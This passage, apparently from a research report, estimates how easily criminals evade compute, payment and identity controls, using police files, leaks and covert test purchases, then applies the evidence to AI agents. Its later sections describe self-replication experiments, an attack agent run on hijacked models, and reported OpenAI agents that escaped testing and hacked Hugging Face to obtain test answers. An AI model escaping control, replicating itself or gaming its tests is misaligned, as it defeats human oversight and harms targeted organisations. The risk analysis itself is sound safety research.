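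Comparing the files with another group's records would be a better test. LockBit's database also leaked, and *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes its contents, including victims, negotiations and Bitcoin addresses. If payments in one leak matched those in the other, both would be more credible.

US prosecutors had evidence against Media Land before the leak. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* dates the indictment to December 2024, though it stayed secret until July 2026. The indictment alleges that criminals using Media Land and a sister company targeted 42 victims in 21 states, and the department puts victims' losses at more than $62 million. No court has ruled on these allegations, and the 42 victims come from one US case and do not include everyone harmed over the firm's lifetime. The department also says that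 some of Media Land's infrastructure operated from Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, so some of it was within reach of Western police.

Media Land had operated for about ten years before the sanctions, according to the National Crime Agency ("almost a decade") and the Australian Federal Police's *AFP supports government sanctions on two dark web services and their operators* (2025). Krebs on Security reported in July 2019 that Media Land's operator, Yalishanda, had already run a bulletproof hosting service for at least a decade, which would make it at least 16 years by the time of the sanctions. The longer figure may include other businesses that Yalishanda had before Media Land.

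Neither figure covers a host's full time in operation, because sanctions do not shut down servers. Aeza, another Russian host, rebranded and set up new infrastructure after the US sanctioned it in July 2025, according to officials cited in The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*.

### Hive's victims and the police files

FBI agents gained access to the control panel of Hive, a ransomware group, in late July 2022. They spent months passing decryption keys to its victims before announcing the operation on 26 January 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) reported more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries. With access to the panel, the FBI could compare the group's list of victims with the reports police had received.

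The Record's *We hacked the hackers* reports that, according to FBI director Christopher Wray, only about 20% of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) gives the same figure as an estimate. Both articles cover the same announcement, so they confirm what Wray said but are not independent evidence that the figure is right.

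Neither source gives the counts behind the 20% estimate. Axios applies it to the seven months of the operation, when the FBI gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims who were under attack. But Hive had been active since June 2021, and the FBI also gave keys to more than 1,000 earlier victims. The estimate could mean that about 60 of 300 victims reported the attack, or about 300 of all 1,500. It is also unclear whether a foreign hospital that called its local police would count as having reported.

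The 20% estimate is close to the 18% of Dutch companies that said in a survey they had gone to the police about ransomware. But former officials told Axios that 20% was much higher than they had expected. Hive often attacked schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and a former FBI agent said that critical infrastructure organisations had become much better at calling the bureau. The rate for other ransomware victims may therefore be lower. To estimate all attacks, an analyst would multiply police reports by five if the rate is 20%, but by ten if it is 10%.

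Like other victim counts, these figures do not show how easily Hive evaded compute or payment controls. The main clue about compute is that investigators found servers in Los Angeles holding some of the group's critical data. Hive was evidently using machines in the United States, but the reports do not explain how it got access to them.

### Services whose records never come to light

Researchers have these records only because police or hackers got into the services. Bijmans and colleagues point out that inside data on bulletproof hosts comes from criminal investigations of specific companies, and police tend to choose large, long-lived targets. MaxiDed offered 2,921 abuse-tolerant packages when it closed, while the largest of five other hosts in the researchers' comparison listed 55.

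A small host with a few trusted customers might never attract the attention that leads to a seizure, and one that regularly deleted its records would leave little to seize. Such hosts could have stricter rules, higher prices or longer-lasting servers than MaxiDed. Large hosts also attract more complaints, so even the direction of the bias in seized records is uncertain.

A host's customer list also leaves out refusals by other companies. Suppose a bulletproof host has 1,000 customers. They may all have gone there first, or each may have applied to ten ordinary providers and been turned away. The host's database would look the same in both cases, although the second involves 10,000 refusals. It would also omit anyone who gave up after being refused elsewhere. The MaxiDed merchants' correspondence with upstream providers may contain some evidence of refusals, but police seized the marketplace's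 records, not the merchants' own.

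## Test purchases and covert applications

Researchers can apply for accounts, company registrations or services themselves, without telling the provider that it is a test. This lets them count refusals, which a criminal host's records leave out. They know how many attempts they made and how each one ended, even when nobody else noticed a success, so they don't need to estimate the probability of detection. Porosity is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but the result applies only to the kind of attempt they made.

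### How many attempts a test needs

If 20 of 50 applications succeed, the best estimate of porosity is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. With 200 successes in 500 applications, the interval would narrow to 36% to 44%.

It is easy to read too much into a test in which every attempt fails. If porosity is p, the chance that 30 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^30, which is still 5% when p is 9.5%:

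(1 − 0.095)^30 = 0.05

Thirty failures in a row are therefore compatible with a porosity of almost 10%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so it takes about 300 straight failures to show that porosity is probably below 1%.

These calculations treat the attempts as independent. Fifty applications to one provider may give a fair estimate for that provider, but they reveal little about the rest of the market.

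### Anonymous shell companies

Findley, Nielson and Sharman's Global Shell Games experiment tested firms that set up shell companies, which have no real business but can own assets and hold bank accounts. International rules require these firms to identify a company's real owner. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results of the experiment and a later repeat.

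In 2010 and 2011, the researchers posed as consultants and sent 7,146 emails to 3,773 firms. They asked what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need.

| Outcome | Emails | Share of emails | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 61.1% | |
| Refusal | 747 | 10.5% | 26.9% |
| Offer that required identification | 1,418 | 19.8% | 51.0% |
| Offer that required none | 616 | 8.6% | 22.2% |

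The last two columns give different comparisons between American firms and those elsewhere. American firms offered a company without identification in response to 9.1% of emails, close to the 8.2% for firms elsewhere. But they answered far fewer emails, so such offers made up 42% of their replies, compared with 16% elsewhere. The share of emails is the better guide to a stranger's chances of getting an offer, while the share of replies better shows how firms treat the customers they deal with, as long as the silent firms were not screening people out by ignoring them.

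Neither column measures exactly how often a criminal would get a company. A firm that made an offer might still have asked for a passport before taking payment. But about half of the firms' requests for identification did not require a certified copy, so a forged scan might have been enough. Counting those replies as successes too would raise porosity from about 9% to 19%.

An attempt takes only an email. At a success rate of 8.6%, someone who wrote to 33 firms would have a 95% chance of at least one offer without identification. Findley and colleagues express this as a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach to get such an offer. The count was more than 25 in offshore financial centres but only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, which had helped write the rules.

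The researchers also randomly varied the customer's nationality and the wording of the email, so they could measure how firms responded to risk without knowing how strict each firm was. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that an offer to pay extra made firms less likely to follow the identification rules. Signs of corruption made firms less likely to reply, but also less likely to ask for proper identification. Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

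The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails, and 10% led to an offer without identification. There is no sign in these results that a decade of stricter rules had made anonymous companies harder to get, but they don't prove that standards fell, because the two rounds covered different firms.

### Bank accounts

Because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, Findley, Nielson and Sharman registered a dozen real companies for their study of banks and kept their emails truthful. Some of the companies were in places that banks should treat as risky, such as Pakistan and the British Virgin Islands, and others were in Australia and New Zealand. In their working paper on the experiment, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), they report sending 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks and getting replies to 22.7%.

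Most of the non-responses had little to do with risk. Before the experiment, the researchers had sent every bank a harmless enquiry, and about 75% did not answer. They phoned 95 of the banks that had not answered and could not reach most of them on their published numbers.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, conclude that banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. The amount of business on offer, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, also made no significant difference. These results are strong evidence that banks were not adjusting their checks to the customer, but they do not show how strict the checks were, because a bank that demanded a passport from everyone would produce the same result as one that never asked for a passport.

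The working paper does not give the overall share of banks that would have opened an account without identifying the owner. Findley and colleagues' 2022 paper combines the bank emails with the second round of shell-company requests, but reports the share of offers without identification as 4% in the text and 7.3% in a table.

ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article from a network of investigative journalists, reports that about a third of the replies in which banks and intermediary firms requested documents did not say these had to be the company owner's. A representative's passport might have been enough, much as MaxiDed's merchants passed hosting companies' checks on behalf of its customers.

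Because the researchers did not submit forged documents, they could find out whether a bank asked for identification, but not whether it would have spotted a forgery.

### Sanctioned names before and after an invasion

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, again used deception, but only with law firms, accountants and other intermediaries. They requested companies and bank accounts under the names of six Russian officials on sanctions lists, changing only the middle initial. For comparison, they sent similar requests under ordinary names from Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

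In 2019 and 2020, in countries with the relevant sanctions, 10 of 236 emails sent under sanctioned names (4.2%) led to an offer without proper identification, compared with 147 of 3,552 sent under ordinary names (4.1%). With only 236 emails, the true rate for sanctioned names could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3% to 7.6%, so the two rates may differ more than these figures suggest. But intermediaries should have turned away nearly all the sanctioned names, and there is no sign that they did.

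The researchers repeated the test in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This time, inquiries under sanctioned names were much less likely to get a reply than those under ordinary names, although the sanctions law had not changed. Intermediaries had also become more reluctant in countries without such sanctions, which suggests that the war mattered more than the law. How easily controls are evaded can evidently change quickly even when the rules stay the same, so the results of even a well-run test may soon be out of date.

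### How long fake engagement lasts

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, regularly buys fake likes, comments and followers to see whether social media platforms remove them. These tests provide evidence of how long fake engagement lasts, as well as whether it gets onto a platform at all. For the latest report, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought fake engagement for 126 of their own posts on seven platforms between September and November 2025. For €252 they received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and they identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered them.

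| Platform | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2024 | Same, 2025 | Fake accounts left after five weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 43% | 18% |
| YouTube | 79% | 56% | 45% |
| VKontakte | 99% | 70% | 4% |
| Facebook | 93% | 79% | 61% |
| Instagram | 99% | 84% | 78% |
| TikTok | Nearly 100% | 68% or 83% | 96% |
| Bluesky | Not tested | 100% | 45% |

The same publication gives two figures for TikTok in 2025, one in a table and one in the text. With either figure, every platform tested in both years removed more fake engagement in 2025 than in 2024. If the daily risk of removal were constant, half of the fake engagement would be gone after about 23 days on X and about 84 days on Facebook.

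The last column shows why a survival time should specify what survived. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96% of the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place, so the customer kept most of what they had paid for. Similarly, closing a fraudulent cloud account has limited effect if the customer has already finished the job they rented the server for.

The accounts in this test probably lasted longer than fake accounts in general. The researchers could find only accounts that had survived long enough to deliver something, which is another case of survivorship bias.

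The purchases do not measure porosity at sign-up either, because the sellers had opened the accounts and outsiders don't know how often the sellers failed. The researchers also opened 28 accounts of their own, but four per platform is too few for a useful estimate, since even four successes in four attempts are compatible with a porosity as low as 47%. The Bluesky accounts do illustrate the difference between opening an account and keeping it. The researchers opened all four without trouble, but about two months into the experiment Bluesky had removed them all.

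### Tracing spam sales to their banks

Test purchases can also show which companies a criminal business depends on. Outsiders can look up a spam shop's web address and servers, but they may have to buy something to learn which bank handles its card payments. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues therefore made more than 100 purchases from such shops for *Click Trajectories*. They chose the shops after analysing nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010.

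A single order could involve many companies. In one case, an email advertising Viagra led to a web address registered through a Russian company, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived ten days later from a supplier in India.

Across the study, a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software advertised in the spam. This could mean that most banks refused such shops, or that the shops had found a few convenient banks and never tried the others. Test purchases cannot show which explanation is right because they identify only the banks that accepted the shops.

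The best way to find out whether a payment chokepoint constrains businesses is to cut them off and observe the effect. The 2014 campaign with PayPal against booters did this, and the resulting disruption suggests that the booters' other ways of taking payment were worse.

### What cryptocurrency changed

Cryptocurrency has weakened the card networks' control over some criminal businesses more than others. Spam shops sold to the general public, who mostly wanted to pay by card. Buyers of fake engagement or bulletproof hosting are probably more willing to use cryptocurrency, which made up a large share of MaxiDed's income. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that sellers of fake engagement now take payment mainly in cryptocurrency.

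Latvia's financial intelligence unit tried to trace ten of the payments made for the NATO test, worth about $230 in total. It could follow only four to addresses that appeared to belong to the sellers. It lost track of the other six in payment services that mix many customers' money.

Cryptocurrency payments can still pass through companies that are able to refuse them. All ten payments started at Binance or Bybit, two large exchanges, and the four traceable ones ended at Binance. One of the receiving addresses apparently belonged to a seller based in Russia. The address received about $265,000 between September 2023 and October 2025, so if the identification is right, this seller had access to a major exchange for almost 26 months. Binance may have broken EU sanctions by serving the seller, depending on which of its companies held the account and who the customer was.

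### What a test of cloud providers would need

None of these researchers tried to rent a server or a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used for most AI work. The results for shell companies and social media are a poor substitute for such a test, because a cloud provider can check a customer's card at sign-up and then watch how they use the machine.

A direct test would not have to be very large. With 300 independent attempts at each of two providers, researchers could distinguish a porosity of 1% from one of 5%:

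| Successes in 300 attempts | Estimated porosity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| 15 | 5% | 3.1% to 8.1% |

The researchers could randomly vary the customer's payment method and identity evidence to learn which checks stop people. They could measure how long accounts survive by keeping the successful ones open and using them for harmless work. To ease the legal problem, senior managers at the provider could approve the test without warning the staff who review applications. The purchases of fake Twitter accounts are a precedent, since Twitter consented to them.

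### How testers differ from offenders

Law and ethics restrict the most informative tests. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement only for non-political posts they had written. Findley and colleagues argue that deception can be justified when it holds powerful institutions to account, and they keep the names of the firms they test secret. But no responsible researcher would attack real victims from a rented server to measure how quickly the provider responds. How long a harmless test account survives may therefore be a poor guide to how long an account used for crime would survive.

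Testers are also less persistent than many criminals. In the first shell-company experiment, testers approached each firm only twice, at least three months apart, whereas a criminal could write again the next day with a better story.

Specialists also learn which firms to approach. An average porosity of 8.6% could mean that every firm accepts 8.6% of improper requests, or that 8.6% of firms accept all of them and the rest accept none. A newcomer choosing firms at random would have the same chance in both cases, but someone who knew the lax firms would always succeed in the second. Sending each firm two equivalent requests can help distinguish the cases. Of the 3,773 firms, about 28 would agree to both requests in the first case and about 325 in the second.

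The choice of supplier can make a similar difference. The Cambridge researchers tried two vendors of phone verifications, and a tester who had bought only from the less reliable one would have greatly underestimated what an experienced buyer could do.

Testers have some advantages over criminals, because they usually have no history of abuse for a provider to recognise and they want only a few accounts. A criminal who needs a thousand servers has to get past checks for links between accounts, which a test with one application per provider would never trigger.

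## What the evidence supports about AI agents

The offenders in police files, leaked databases and covert tests are people, but some AI researchers cite these cases as evidence of what an AI agent could obtain.

### The argument from cybercrime

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a well-known version of this argument in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Rogue replication means that AI agents copy themselves and operate outside human control. The reasoning has three steps:

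1. Fraud already earns criminals a lot of money, and capable agents could take a share of it.
2. The agents could spend that money on AI chips, because many sellers barely check who is buying.
3. They could run more copies of themselves on those chips, and the copies could earn more.

METR concluded that there was no decisive barrier to this, although its staff disagreed about how large such a population of agents could become.

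As a hypothetical example, if a type of fraud brought in $3 billion a year and agents captured 5% of it, they would have $150 million a year to spend. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two H100s, which are common high-end AI chips, at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, the agents could afford between 4,300 and 6,800 H100s all year, if someone kept renting to them.

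Critics argue that it would be much easier to stop AI agents from paying for compute than from earning money through crime. A fraudster needs only a few victims among millions of people, whereas far fewer companies sell large amounts of compute, and governments could require them to check every customer. Running more copies of an agent would also require more purchases, which would increase the chances of discovery. The history of email spam partly supports the critics, because although spammers could easily replace their servers, they depended on a handful of banks.

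Defenders of the argument reply that many AI chips are already in private hands and that nobody tracks them. Agents could pay people to buy hardware, and some countries might keep their rules lax to attract business. These are good reasons to think that agents could get some compute, but they don't show how much. Human-level agents could be hard to eliminate even if the world could shut them out of most of the chip supply. The main disagreement is about how much compute agents could get, and cybercrime records are least informative on that question.

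### Three claims that need different evidence

"Criminals get past these controls, so agents could too" can mean at least three things.

| Claim | What would support it | Some of the best evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Some route to compute exists | One well-documented case | MaxiDed's merchants rented servers from 394 legitimate hosting companies |
| A typical attempt succeeds | A count of attempts and refusals | 8.6% of emails to shell-company firms led to an offer without identification, but there seems to be no similar test of cloud providers |
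| One actor can hold large-scale compute for months | A record of what one actor held over time | MaxiDed had 1,620 active servers at its peak, but many customers shared them |

There is no serious doubt that people have some way to evade compute and payment controls. A capable AI agent would probably have one too, although it might need a person's help to use it.

Whether a typical attempt succeeds is much less certain, partly because an agent needs several things at once. Suppose it needs a server, a payment account and a phone number, and each attempt to get one of them has a 10% chance of success. A single try at all three would work one time in 1,000. If the agent could make 30 independent tries at each, its chance of getting all three would rise to 88%:

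(1 − 0.9^30)³ = 0.88

The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether providers recognise an agent that returns after a refusal and share what they know. If they do, the chance stays much closer to one in 1,000.

Holding large-scale compute for months is harder still. If 10% of applications succeeded and each server lasted 14 days, an agent would have to make about 714 applications a day to hold 1,000 servers, by Little's law. With eight H100s per server, the total rent would be $15 million to $23 million a month. An agent could make fewer applications by signing a few large contracts, but a provider is likely to look more closely at a customer who wants hundreds of servers.

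No criminal case in the earlier sections comes close to this. That is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because few criminals have needed so much computing power. Limited demand also seems to have kept MaxiDed small, and police closed it in 2018, before large language models were widely used. Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines want as much computing power as they can get, so they would be a better comparison than fraudsters.

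### Evidence that fits both tight and porous controls

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a provider's controls have a porosity of either 1% (tight) or 50% (porous), and an observer thinks the two are equally likely. Criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, and 0.6% of those who get through end up in a public criminal case. Tight controls would lead to about six cases a year, and porous ones to about 300. The table compares two kinds of evidence, news of at least one case and the results of five covert applications to the provider.

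| Evidence | Probability if tight | Probability if porous | Likelihood ratio (porous to tight) | Observer's new belief that controls are porous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one criminal case this year | 99.8% | Almost 100% | 1.002 | 50.1% |
| All five covert applications fail | 95.1% | 3.1% | 0.03 | 3% |
| At least two of the five succeed | 0.1% | 81.3% | About 830 | 99.9% |

The criminal case tells the observer almost nothing, because it was nearly certain either way.

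The number of cases would help only if the observer also knew how many people had tried. Porous controls would also lead to six cases if there had been 2,000 attempts instead of 100,000.

A steady stream of arrests is therefore very weak evidence of how easily the controls are evaded, as are most announcements of seized servers and most new threat reports. Five covert applications to a provider are better evidence than any of these, at least about that provider.

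### How agents differ from human offenders

Even if we knew the porosity that human criminals face, an agent's could be higher or lower.

People have several advantages over AI agents. They can appear on a video call, collect a SIM card or show a genuine passport. They have accomplices, and some have spent years building a reputation on criminal forums. Some also live in countries that will not extradite them.

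An agent could buy some of this help from resellers such as MaxiDed's merchants, who may not care whether a customer is human. But anyone the agent hired could cheat it, report it or get arrested.

Prison does not deter an AI agent as it does a person, so controls that rely partly on fear of arrest may be less effective against agents. But agents still run on physical servers, which police can seize.

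Agents can also apply for accounts cheaply. The smallest model that copied itself in the 2026 replication tests ran on one A100, an older AI chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. If an application took ten minutes, the computing would cost 17 to 33 cents. If 1% of applications succeeded, each account would cost $17 to $33 in computing, plus the cost of phone numbers, payment cards and anything else the provider requires.

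Large numbers are less of an advantage if the copies fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies each face a 10% risk of shutdown every month. If the risks are independent, about 282 copies will still be running after a year, and at least one almost certainly will be. Suppose instead that all the copies share a trait that identifies them, and that each month there is a 10% chance that providers discover it and shut them all down. The average number of survivors is still 282, but there is a 72% chance that none survive.

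It is unclear which case is more realistic. Pasquini and colleagues could usually identify a model from its writing, so copies of one model probably share some detectable traits. But Air and colleagues found that agents moved files and set up their copies differently from one run to the next, which would make a single detection rule less reliable.

The need for compute is probably an agent's biggest disadvantage. The table compares the monthly rent for a criminal's server with the rent for hardware to run AI models of different sizes, using the same chip prices as before.

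| Use | Hardware | Approximate monthly rent |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-tolerant physical server at MaxiDed | One server | $146 |
| Small AI model | One A100 | $730 to $1,460 |
| Medium AI model | Two H100s | $3,650 to $5,840 |
| Hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters | At least 63 H100s | $115,000 to $184,000 |

In the last row, the model needs 5,000 gigabytes of memory, assuming half a byte per parameter, and each chip provides 80 gigabytes. A fraudster can do a lot of damage from a cheap server, but an agent running a very large model would need a large income and would stand out more as a customer. This disadvantage shrinks as smaller models improve.

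### RepliBench and newer tests

Researchers have also directly tested whether agents can do what replication requires. The AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) uses 20 families of tasks to test four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model), installing them on new machines, acquiring money or compute, and keeping access to that compute.

The institute tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when it attempted only their hardest versions. These are "pass@10" scores, which means a model gets credit if at least one of ten tries succeeds. If the tries are independent, a 50% score requires a success rate of only 6.7% per try:

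1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 = 0.50

A model with that success rate could do well on the benchmark and still fail at a provider that blocks an applicant after two or three attempts.

The models were good at using compute providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at a simple identity check that required a fake ID and a matching selfie. That result is already old, and the institute expected scores on this task to improve substantially because image generators had advanced since the test.

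For safety, RepliBench used simulated versions of services such as cloud providers and payment companies. The simulations test whether a model can complete a sign-up process, but a real provider may also check the payment card, compare the application with earlier frauds, and watch what the customer does next. RepliBench therefore can't measure porosity or survival time at a real chokepoint. The simulations may also have made some models look less capable than they were, because the models noticed that the services weren't real and refused to continue.

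According to Air and colleagues, the institute later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes another test, in which agents managed a realistic computer cluster under pressure to keep its services running. More than half of the models tried to copy themselves. These agents already had access to the cluster, so the test is evidence about whether agents would try to replicate, not whether they could get compute from someone else.

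Air and colleagues went further and tested whether AI agents could carry out the whole process of breaking into a machine and installing a working AI model on it. The agents were told to do this, so the results show what they can do, but not whether they would do it without being told.

| Model | Release | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
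| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a model that anyone can download. But a small Qwen model copied itself in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. In one demonstration, it spread from its first machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

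The researchers made the target machines easy to attack. Each had a single simple flaw and no active defences, stored its login details where the agent could find them, and had suitable chips. The agents also knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with enough computing power would probably be the main bottleneck on the open internet.

An agent that steals compute never applies for an account, so even a perfect sign-up check would not stop it. Stopping it depends on how quickly the machine's owner notices. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, which the paper contrasts with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. That comparison may be too favourable to the agent, because an owner of expensive AI chips might notice unauthorised use much sooner.

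*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative". It considers two studies, counting RepliBench as evidence against the ability and the other as evidence for it. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that agents can replicate. The review was published in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the rise in Claude's success rate from 6% to 81%.

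### The agent that used hijacked models

In October 2026 the security firm Symantec described an attack agent designed to run on other people's AI models. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the firm had captured the agent's instructions that summer with a decoy made to look like an unprotected AI service. Hijacking a model lets attackers avoid paying for it and having their accounts banned.

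Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, explains that human operators sent the decoy their full instructions for the agent. These told it to look for new targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The agent could therefore work unattended, but its operators had chosen its goal, and neither account suggests that it had escaped their control.

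The decoy recorded the instructions but did not carry them out, so the case shows what the operators wanted the agent to do, not how often it succeeded or how long it could keep using a hijacked model. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 requests. This is not a count of agents, because most of the requests were scans for AI services, attempts to use stolen keys and similar probes.

On 12 June 2026, Sysdig, another security firm, saw attackers use a hijacked model to drive a hacking tool. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running AI models, in more than 130 countries, so an agent could very likely find *some* model to use without passing an identity check. Many may run models too weak to be useful, and some may be decoys.

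A hijacked model only answers requests, so an agent trying to run its own weights would need a machine where it could install them. An agent that could work with any capable model would have an easier time, because it could switch to another when an owner cut off its access.

Many recent cases involve even more human direction. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) describes attackers who typed commands by hand until security software stopped them, then returned the next day with commands that appeared to be AI-written. Like most cases in AI developers' misuse reports, this is evidence about people who use AI. They can supply the documents and bank accounts that an agent on its own would lack.

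### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 came closer to an agent acting outside human control. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that models OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to get the answers to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents worked together on the board and around 700 took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

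Experts disagree about what to call this. Observers told Booth that it was the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. But cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had "not gone rogue", because it had cheated while doing the task it was given.

On either view, the incident is weak evidence about compute and payment controls, because OpenAI was already running these agents and they did not have to rent servers or pass an identity check to run.

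The incident is better evidence about detection. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, starting in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. If nobody had made the connection, the police file might have recorded only an attack by an unknown hacker. Cybercrime records can therefore include attacks by agents that nobody has recognised as agents.

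### What no sightings would mean

Suppose that nobody has ever seen an AI agent rent its own servers and run outside human control. How many could there be?

Let N be the expected number of such agents and d the chance of detecting each one. If detections are independent, the expected number of sightings is N × d, and under the Poisson distribution the probability of seeing none is e^(−N × d). The 95% upper bound is the value of N at which this probability falls to 5%:

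e^(−N × d) = 0.05

N = 3.0 / d

| Detection probability (d) | Upper bound with no sightings | Upper bound with one sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 5 |
| 10% | 30 | 47 |
| 1% | 300 | 474 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,744 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. If nobody has seen such an agent and d is 1%, the true number could be anywhere from zero to 300.

The value of d could easily be low, because someone has to notice the agent and then recognise what it is. If people notice 20% of such agents and recognise 5% of those, d is 1%. An agent that pays its bills and attacks nobody would leave no victims to report it and might never touch a honeypot. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect or attribute.

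How much the absence of sightings should count depends on d, the chance of sighting any given agent. If d is 10%, seeing none is about 22,000 times as likely if there are no such agents as if there are about 100. That likelihood ratio would almost settle the question between the two possibilities. If d is 1%, the ratio is only 2.7, and someone who started with even odds would still give a 27% chance to there being about 100 agents.

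The bound also assumes that detections are independent. If every agent is a copy of the same model and hides in the same way, investigators may find nearly all of them or none. Averaging d across those possibilities would then make the bound look much safer than it is.

Researchers could measure d instead of guessing it. With the consent of senior managers, they could run harmless test agents at a cloud provider and see how many its staff identified. If the staff identified five out of 20, the best estimate of d would be 25%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 47%. If they found no other agents at that provider, the upper bound would be about 12 agents, or 27 using the low end of the interval. These bounds would apply only to agents that behaved like the test ones.
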